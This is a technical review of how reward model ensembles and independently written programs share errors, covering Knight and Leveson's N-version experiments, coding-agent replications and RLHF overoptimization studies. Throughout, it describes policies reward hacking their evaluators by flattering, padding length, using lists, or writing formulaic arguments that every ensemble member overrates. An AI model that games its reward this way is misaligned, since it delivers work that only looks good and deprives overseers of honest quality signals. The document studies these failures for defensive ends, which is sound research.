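Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar result for two models that accept or reject factual claims, and find a partial way around it. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a developer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent, and this check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

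One study tested 15 open-weight language models. On three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, typically 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Contradictions alone established a minimum shared error rate of 2 to 11 per cent. They gave no useful maximum, so a pair of models that never contradict themselves could still share many mistakes.

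A similar check could work for some reward models. If all members give top scores to two answers that contradict each other on a point of fact, they have overrated at least one. But flattery, padding and a confident tone have no logical opposite to test in this way, and they are the kinds of features a policy can learn to exploit.

The models' internal activations provide more information than their verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on these activations to pick out false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim from the same dataset, it ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time. On datasets it had not seen in training, this fell to around 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The detector also needed labelled examples, so it can reduce the need for labels but not remove it.

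### When the quality measure is noisy

To estimate shared error, a researcher needs some measure of true quality, such as a gold reward model. Errors in that measure look like errors that all the ensemble members share. If the measure underrates a response by 1 point, every member appears to overrate that response by an extra point.

Afrin and Shihab show that if the measure's errors are independent of the members' errors and have variance τ², the apparent variance of the mean error is too high by τ². Disagreement stays the same, because a mistake in the measure does not move the members' scores relative to each other. They simulated four members with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, for which the true variance of the mean error is 0.625:

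| Variance of the measure's errors | Estimate from one measure | Estimate from two measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The noise also raises the measured correlation between members. In the last row, the correlation would appear to be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the effective number of members 1.2 instead of 1.6. A study that relies on one independent but noisy measure will therefore make an ensemble look worse than it is.

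For the correction, the researcher calculates the ensemble's error on each response against each of two measures, then takes the covariance of the two results instead of the variance of either. The ensemble's real error contributes its full variance because it appears in both results, while each measure's own error appears in only one and drops out on average.

This works only if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. An error common to both measures would still look like one that the members share. If the measures have the same weakness as the members, the bias runs the other way, and the estimate of shared error comes out too low. Three reward models and a gold model that all like long answers would show no shared error for length at all. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing measures that work differently, such as an exact answer checker with a held-out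 judge. That is possible for mathematics, but few open-ended questions come with an answer checker. (The two held-out reward models they compared on open-ended prompts tended to rank responses in opposite orders.)

### What a very large ensemble converges to

The results so far concern the error in a score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the quality of a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score changes as the ensemble grows. The analysis assumes that the members are independent draws from one training process and that policy training finds the exact optimum of the standard objective, which penalizes divergence from the starting policy.

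If the members' errors average out to zero on every response, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained directly on the gold reward as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of members, so halving it takes four times as many members. If the training process has a consistent bias, the policy converges at the same rate, but towards the best policy for the biased reward. The paper reports no ensemble experiments, but offers this as an explanation for the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, in which ensembles remove individual errors and keep the common ones.

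The biased optimum can be much worse than the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives a sound answer half the time and a flattering answer half the time. The sound answer is worth 1 and the flattering one 0, but reward models from this training process score them 1 and 1.5 on average. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales. With β at 0.1, it gives the flattering answer 99.3 per cent of the time. Average quality falls from 0.5 to 0.007, whereas training on the gold reward would raise it to almost exactly 1. With β at 1, average quality falls only to 0.38, but training on the gold reward would raise it only to 0.73.

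Adding members to the ensemble makes this failure more likely. If individual errors shift the difference between the two scores with a standard deviation of 1, a single reward model scores the sound answer higher 31 per cent of the time by chance. The mean score of 25 such models favours the sound answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

The proof that the gap shrinks has two parts. First, the typical distance between the ensemble's mean score and the average reward model falls as 1/√J. Second, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gold rewards of policies optimized for two reward functions differ by at most a constant times the distance between the functions. In the worst case they allow for, with scores between −1 and 1, that constant can be about 7 when β is 1 and nearly 5 billion when β is 0.1. These worst cases are a poor guide to a typical ensemble, but they show that a developer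 can't tell from the 1/√J rate alone whether five members are enough.

The paper also identifies a way the Bradley-Terry formula could produce such a bias. Suppose annotators compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. The data then determine a ranking within each group but not which group is better. A reward model could add 10 points to every answer in one group without fitting the data any worse. This changes which response wins, whereas adding the same amount to every response to a prompt would be harmless. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model may well learn the same offset, and more data of the same kind could not correct this shared error.

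### A policy that keeps adapting

All of these results assume fixed reward models, and the search bound also assumes that errors average zero over the responses searched. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches in which each new response depends on earlier scores. This requires the next response's error to average zero and have the same thin tails, whatever the earlier responses and scores were. They warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy to regions where the scores are no longer well calibrated.

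Suppose a policy opens some responses with a compliment and gets an extra point for it from every member of the ensemble. After the next update, most of its responses open with a compliment, so the ensemble's average error is close to 1, and further search starts from there. For five members with a correlation of 0.4, the bound for a single batch of 320 responses is 2.4. If the policy instead learns from ten successive batches of 32, and each batch offers as much new error to exploit as the first, the bound is 1.9 per batch, or 19 in total.

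Errors may not keep accumulating at this rate. The members might start to disagree as the responses become stranger, and a cautious aggregation rule could then lower the scores of those responses. Developers can also collect new preference data on the policy's latest responses and retrain the members, though the policy then adapts to the new ensemble. Neither the bound nor the convergence theorem describes this process, because the developer measured σ and ρ at the start, on responses that the policy may no longer write.

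## Experiments with independently written software

Only measurement can show how often separately built systems fail together. Programs suit such tests well because their output is either right or wrong, and a computer can test them on a million inputs without a human judge.

In N-version programming, a component called the voter passes on the output that the majority of versions produced, so a system of three versions is right whenever at least two of them are. According to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), some engineers argued that the individual versions could therefore be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyist programmers. These arguments assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail together, which no earlier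 experiment had tested rigorously.

### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write a simple anti-missile program in Pascal from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference book.

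Students at Virginia wrote nine versions and students at Irvine wrote 18. Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because a common test would have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

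Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. The average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson started from each version's measured failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the versions failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures in a million inputs would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post that compares this experiment with a later one. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Under independence, the count would typically differ from 127 by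 only about 11.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some pairs overlapped far more than this average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of shared failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one.

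### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson's test rules out independent failures at a constant rate, but it doesn't show why the failures coincide. Anyone choosing members for an ensemble needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The simplest cause is that several programmers made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounded numbers it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

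Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found that apparently unrelated logical errors caused correlated failures. They attribute this to special cases that are difficult in several parts of the solution at once, so two programmers can mishandle the same input in different parts of their programs. Running the programs on the same inputs would reveal this overlap, but comparing their faults would not. They also conclude that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

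A third cause, which Bishop calls "error masking", requires no shared difficulty. The structure of the task hides errors on most inputs and exposes them on the rest. Suppose two versions each make an internal error in one run in 1,000, independently of each other. The erroneous value goes into a step that outputs "true" if any of several conditions is true. In 90 per cent of runs some other condition is true, so the error has no effect. Each version therefore visibly fails in one run in 10,000. If these visible failures were independent, both versions would fail together in one run in 100 million. The actual rate is one in 10 million, because the same inputs expose the errors in both versions.

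The launch interceptor task contains many such steps, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. His analysis indicates that masking could make joint failures in this task ten or even a hundred times as common as independence predicts. That could explain much of the average excess, but hardly the 323 joint failures of one pair of programs, about a thousand times the expected number.

Tests of reward models can produce a similar effect. If a test records only which of two responses a model ranks higher, small scoring errors will change the result only when the responses are close in quality. Two reward models with independent scoring errors would then seem to share mistakes, because both rank these close pairs wrongly more often.

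### The dispute over the result

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main objection was that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. Avizienis argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in the published UCLA experiments. In one of those experiments, single versions failed on 27 per cent of inputs and groups of three failed on 20 per cent, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the inputs might have been unusually difficult.

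The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. The students had already tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson saw no evidence that more testing removes shared faults in particular. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson found this intuitive because the people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

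Another complaint was that the experiment's 6-page specification left less room for diversity than the 64-page specification in a UCLA experiment on flight control software. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification reduced diversity because it prescribed the algorithms.

Joseph objected to the definition of failure because, if two of three versions give different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system does not output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but less so of best-of-n selection, where a developer can discard a response that the reward models disagree about and choose another.

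The critics also cited the UCLA flight control experiment, in which the team found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before acceptance. But this count doesn't show that failures were independent, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the UCLA team had not published a test of independence. Researchers including Kelly did test for it in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, and they rejected independence.

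Better development methods reduced the number of shared faults. Bishop counts eight similar faults among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, but only two among 12 programs in a later flight control experiment with stricter procedures. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of those 12 programs had no known faults. The critics were right that the development process matters, but voting also has less to correct when programs are nearly faultless.

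The use of students remains a fair concern for all the university experiments in the dispute. The only direct evidence on the effect of experience is anecdotal. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular program. In 2013, Salako and Strigini still described the experimental evidence as limited and hard to generalise, especially to highly reliable systems.

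### When voting still pays

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but do not necessarily eliminate it. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several diverse versions running in parallel are much better than even a single state-of-the-art program, and that they pay for themselves in the long run.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked this argument against the launch interceptor data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). A majority vote of three versions failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often. Most of the theoretical benefit was missing, but a 19-fold reduction is still large.

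Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improved. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions from the data one at a time. The 19-fold advantage fell to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten. The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite trend. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in an operating condition where a single version failed on 0.64 per cent of inputs, but only about twofold in one where a single version failed on 0.004 per cent. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a much larger study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website, which also found that the benefit shrinks as the versions become more reliable.

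Groups differed widely around these averages. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, 60 to 80 per cent of the groups of three never failed, depending on the operating condition, while a tenth reduced failures by 20 per cent or less. A developer builds only one group and might get either kind. Single versions also varied. Six of the 27 launch interceptor programs never failed in a million runs, so voting could not have improved on them, but nobody could have identified those six from the acceptance test.

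### Diverse software in aircraft, railways and reactors

Engineers adopted diverse software before this argument was settled. Knight and Leveson describe two early cases. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control points and signals, and any disagreement turned the signals red. Bishop also describes the CANDU nuclear reactors, in which two different computer systems each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism.

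The designers treat disagreement as a reason to fall back on something safe, or let either system act alone. None of them relies on a majority to find the right answer. These designs still fail if both programs make the same mistake, and taking the minimum of several reward scores has the same weakness.

The safety record of such systems is hard to interpret. Littlewood and colleagues note that companies rarely publish reliability data for critical systems. They cite tentative estimates of between one failure per million hours and one per 100 million hours for aviation software that had prompted official safety directives. Flight control software is usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Establishing that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without failure. Even a perfect record would not show how much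 diversity contributed, because there is no comparable fleet flying with a single version.

Shared failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that landed in Taipei in June 2020. All three of its primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of the problem. According to DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are, so they usually treat dissimilarity as extra protection on top of the standard's other requirements. Developers of reward models could reasonably treat diversity the same way.

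### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original launch interceptor specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 different models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs and were then run on the million random inputs.

As in 1986, most of the programs were very reliable, and 27 of them never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. One very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the expected number. Without it, independence would predict only about 30 coincident failures, and almost all of the actual ones would remain. So although the excess was tenfold among the students, the smaller ratio here doesn't show that the agents'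 failures were more independent.

These failures came mainly from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line and fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly concludes that the points don't fit.

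This mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several vendors. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The mistake was avoidable, though, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed on any input.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

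The published counts fit together exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. That makes it possible to separate the effect of voting on shared and individual failures:

| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed practically all of the individual failures, most of which came from the one very poor program, but only a sixth of the shared ones. A program chosen at random has the shared mistake 37.5 per cent of the time. A group fails on the shared inputs if it includes at least two of the 18 programs with the mistake, as 31 per cent of groups do.

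### Twelve models and 224 problems

The launch interceptor is a single problem with its own difficulties, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming-contest problems, with about 30 tests per problem. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

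They measured reliability as how often a program or a vote passed all of a problem's tests. It averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To judge these modest gains, they calculated

share of possible gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

Groups of three versions written by more than one model achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When one model wrote all the versions, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Combining models helped considerably but still achieved less than half of the possible gain.

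Some combinations did better. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Yet no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. A developer who knew from test results that GPT-OSS was the best model would have done better to use it alone.

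The researchers calculated the expected overlap by assuming that all tests for a problem are equally hard. Some of the excess could therefore reflect differences in difficulty, so they analysed ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. An average of 66 per cent of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, compared with 72 per cent on edge cases.

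They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which was to work out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall figures, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. These programs might look fairly diverse on a random sample of inputs, but someone who understood the flaw could probably construct an input on which most of them would fail.

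Stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones often made the same simple errors as one another. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so it does not show how far this trend continues. Even the stronger models tended to repeat their own mistakes from one program to the next.

### What carries over to reward models

The finding most likely to apply to reward models is that building systems separately does not make their failures independent. It held for students who had never met and for AI models from different companies, though the two groups worked on different problems. Most reward models share so much training data that they are less separate than the students' programs were.

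The size of the effect will not carry over directly to reward models, because its upper limit depends on how often each one fails. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs can fail together up to 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For two reward models that each misjudge 10 per cent of responses, the limit is ten times. A smaller ratio for reward models would therefore not mean that they were more independent.

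The aggregation rule may matter more for reward models than it did for most of these programs. A group of three coding-agent programs loses the vote on the shared inputs if at least two members have the circle mistake, which happens in 31 per cent of groups. All three have it in only about 5 per cent, so most groups that lose the vote still contain a program without the mistake. For many tasks a voter can't make use of that program, because there is no way to tell which of the differing outputs is correct. But when a manipulated response scores too high on some reward models, taking the minimum of the scores corrects the error if even one model doesn't share it.

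All of these experiments used inputs chosen without regard to where the programs fail, which is a much easier test for an ensemble than facing an adversary. The average group of three in the 1986 data failed on 37 inputs in a million. That rate might be acceptable in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds one of those inputs can submit it every time.

Such inputs may also lie close together. Knight and Paul Ammann varied two coordinates, held all other inputs fixed, and mapped where some of the launch interceptor programs failed (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). At the resolution of the maps, the failures formed areas with no correct outputs inside them. One area was tens of billions of times larger than another. Random testing would quickly find the larger area and almost never the smaller one, but an attacker who can study the program may find either.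 Every neighbouring point in that area would also cause a failure.

These maps suggested a possible defence to Ammann and Knight: running the same program again on slightly shifted inputs, some of which might fall outside the area of failure. For a reward model, this would mean scoring several paraphrases of a response. In their tests, small shifts escaped some faults easily and others only rarely, depending on the size and shape of the area.

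## Experiments that optimize against reward model ensembles

Unlike the software experiments, tests of reward model ensembles usually include a search for inputs that the members get wrong. Researchers optimize a policy against the combined score, then check with a separate measure of quality whether the responses improved. In most experiments, the members differ only in their random seed.

### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

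Gao and colleagues, who introduced the gold reward model in 2022, studied single reward models. According to Coste and colleagues' summary, overoptimization persisted at every reward model size, though larger models and more preference data reduced it. A larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model, so an ensemble of finetuned copies looked like an alternative that would take less compute.

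In a paper published the same year, Gleave and Irving used disagreement between the members of such an ensemble to choose which comparisons to add to the training data. According to Afrin and Shihab, this worked no better than choosing at random, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

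Coste and colleagues had more success by optimizing against the ensemble directly. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. They then trained five small reward models on these labels with different seeds, using models with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. Human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons, so the researchers also made a version of the data with a random 25 per cent of the labels flipped.

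The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single member's, and none of the aggregation rules led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the advantage grew to as much as 75 per cent. Selecting by the plain mean led to overoptimization in this case, but selecting by the minimum or by the mean with a variance penalty did not.

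Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for diverging from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

Two aspects of this experiment favor ensembles. First, random label noise doesn't systematically favor any type of response. If annotators would prefer response A 90 per cent of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces this to 70 per cent, and a 60 per cent preference becomes 55 per cent, so the labels still favor A. With enough data, a reward model would therefore still learn the right order. With limited data, much of the damage is accidental error that averaging can reduce. In contrast, someone who flips labels to promote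 a particular feature does change the order, and teaches every member the same mistake.

Second, the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the evaluation could not reveal a systematic weakness in the labels.

### Five pretraining seeds and five finetuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and also varied the pretraining seed. They used T5, a family of Google language models, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they fine-tuned each of five pretrained models with five different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could assemble pretrain and finetune ensembles of five members each.

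The first task was to summarize Reddit posts, the second was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, and the third was to summarize news articles using only claims that the source text supports. For the third task, the reward models learned from individual examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

The 25 reward models looked almost interchangeable on ordinary tests. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones identified the preferred summary 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness task.

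The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best response and the others to score it. Reward models built from the same pretrained model as the first scored the response higher than those built from a different one, because they shared some of the first model's errors, as the probability models of common influences would predict. During reinforcement learning, reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses as it moved away from its starting point, especially if they had different pretraining seeds.

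To evaluate the ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues compared each optimized policy with the policy before optimization. A larger T5 reward model, with higher accuracy than any member, decided which response was better. On Reddit summaries with best-of-n selection, the largest reward models gave these results:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate | Losing share |
|---|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% | 14.7% |
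| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The finetune ensemble removed about a seventh of the single model's losses, and the pretrain ensemble removed about a third. This is a worthwhile gain from changing only a seed, but far less than five independent reward models should achieve.

The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their mistakes. The researchers therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on this data, to compare the responses. PaLM 2 also preferred the responses obtained with ensembles to those obtained with single reward models on both preference tasks. The pretrain ensemble had a clear lead in best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, but on helpfulness the differences between kinds of ensemble were not statistically significant.

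During reinforcement learning, scores from the larger T5 model sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and least with pretrain ensembles, where it happened only with the smallest members. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more of these declines. The T5 evaluator, trained on the same preferences as the reward models, evidently did not detect some of the damage, so a gold model of this kind can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

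Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did. This may be partly because it gains less reward for the same amount of movement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n selection came close to the highest reward theoretically possible at a given divergence from the starting policy, while three common training algorithms fell well short. A policy trained with one of these algorithms has to move further to reach the same reward, and may leave the range in which the reward models are reliable.

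The cautious aggregation rules helped less than in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, the differences between rules were small, and the minimum was worse overall. One plausible explanation is that the random label noise in the earlier experiment produced more errors specific to individual reward models, which cautious rules can catch.

### Habits that every member rewarded

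Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained policies' responses. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of responses were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The share was about the same when a policy was trained against any one of three of the five ensemble members alone.

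On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the original text. Annotators had slightly favored both longer summaries and copying, but the trained policy went far beyond anything they had approved. Summaries trained for factuality instead became shorter and dropped many of their numbers, since a summary with few specific claims has little that can contradict the source. All the ensemble members rewarded these shorter, less specific summaries, which is probably why ensembles helped little on this task and why varying the pretraining seed hardly helped at all.

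The members disagreed more as the policy changed, but this didn't protect the ensemble. As a possible explanation, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. Optimization can move responses into regions where every member extends the same trend.

Suppose, for example, that the training summaries are 20 to 40 words long and slightly longer ones tend to be better. Three reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for each word beyond 30. The data contain no examples from which they could learn the length at which to stop adding points.

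| Length | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 words | 5.6, 7.0, 8.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 6.35 |
| 300 words | 21.6, 27.0, 32.4 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 17.28 |

The members disagree far more about the longest summary than about the shortest, yet every rule ranks the longest first. The variance penalty grows with the square of the distance from 30 words, so it eventually lowers the combined score, but only beyond 405 words. More members trained with new seeds would learn similar slopes. Adding a reward model that had learned from examples of rambling summaries, and scored the 300-word summary −5, would stop the minimum rule from ranking that summary first.

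The ensemble members in this experiment shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus, and preference data (or, for the factual task, labels). The experiment therefore shows the value of changing the pretraining seed, but it doesn't measure how much more a developer would gain from using another architecture or corpus.

It doesn't test different preference data either. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that did, using two reward models trained on separate parts of a preference dataset. Bai and colleagues optimized a policy against one model and measured the result with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the second model did not share all of the first one's errors. It may still have shared many, since both started from language models pretrained on the same data.

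### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

Running five full reward models takes roughly five times the computation of running one, so several groups have looked for ways to use less. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained model and trains small matrices that modify its behavior, so an ensemble can store the large model once, with a separate set of small matrices for each member. With weight-averaged reward models, or WARM, the developer fine-tunes several reward models, averages their parameters, and uses only the resulting model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both lines of work have covered only members that differ in fine-tuning.

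This restriction is hard to avoid for WARM because averaging parameters requires models with the same architecture and generally works only if they started from the same pretrained model. The merged model also produces a single score, so it isn't possible to take the minimum of several scores or measure how much they disagree.

Training only the scoring heads takes even less compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads trained on the same preference data on top of one frozen model, Google's Gemma 2B. On each of four test sets, the variance between their scores had a median above 3 and a mean above 4. Some of that variance may not reflect disagreement about which response is better, because a reward model can add a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt without changing their ranking. All ten heads also receive the same internal representation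 of the text, so if the frozen model represents a sound argument and a superficially similar bad one in the same way, no head can score them differently.

Ensembles that differ only in their finetuning seeds have also performed worse than some methods that run a single reward model. In *UMM-RM* (2026), Fu and Xue copied parts of one model several times, trained the copies together to specialize, and merged them back into one. They compared the result with WARM and with a four-member seed ensemble under three aggregation rules. With most settings of their method, reinforcement learning generally reached higher gold scores than with any of these alternatives, but the scores still declined after peaking.

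Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, change how the policy learns from the reward model but leave the reward model itself unchanged. Their method gives less weight to responses whose score would cross the average for the prompt if the scoring head changed slightly. In most of their settings, it had a higher win rate under the gold model than a seed ensemble with a variance penalty. Both groups tested their own methods, but their results suggest developers shouldn't assume a seed ensemble is the best use of extra computation.

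### Evaluators from four model families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests a much more varied ensemble. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came from an evaluator model rather than from checking the answer. The evaluator read the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

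Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy that served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost as quickly as with the true answers. But when they continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the final answer many times.

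The researchers then averaged rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again learned to produce formulaic arguments that most evaluators scored highly.

This happened even though averaging logarithms gives a very low probability a lot of weight. Suppose three evaluators assign a probability of 0.99 to "Yes" and the fourth assigns 0.01. The average logarithm is −1.16, lower than the −0.92 for a solution to which all four assign 0.4. One evaluator could therefore have made these arguments score poorly, provided that it kept assigning them low probabilities as the policy adapted. Rentschler and Roberts did not test the minimum, which would have given such an evaluator even more influence.

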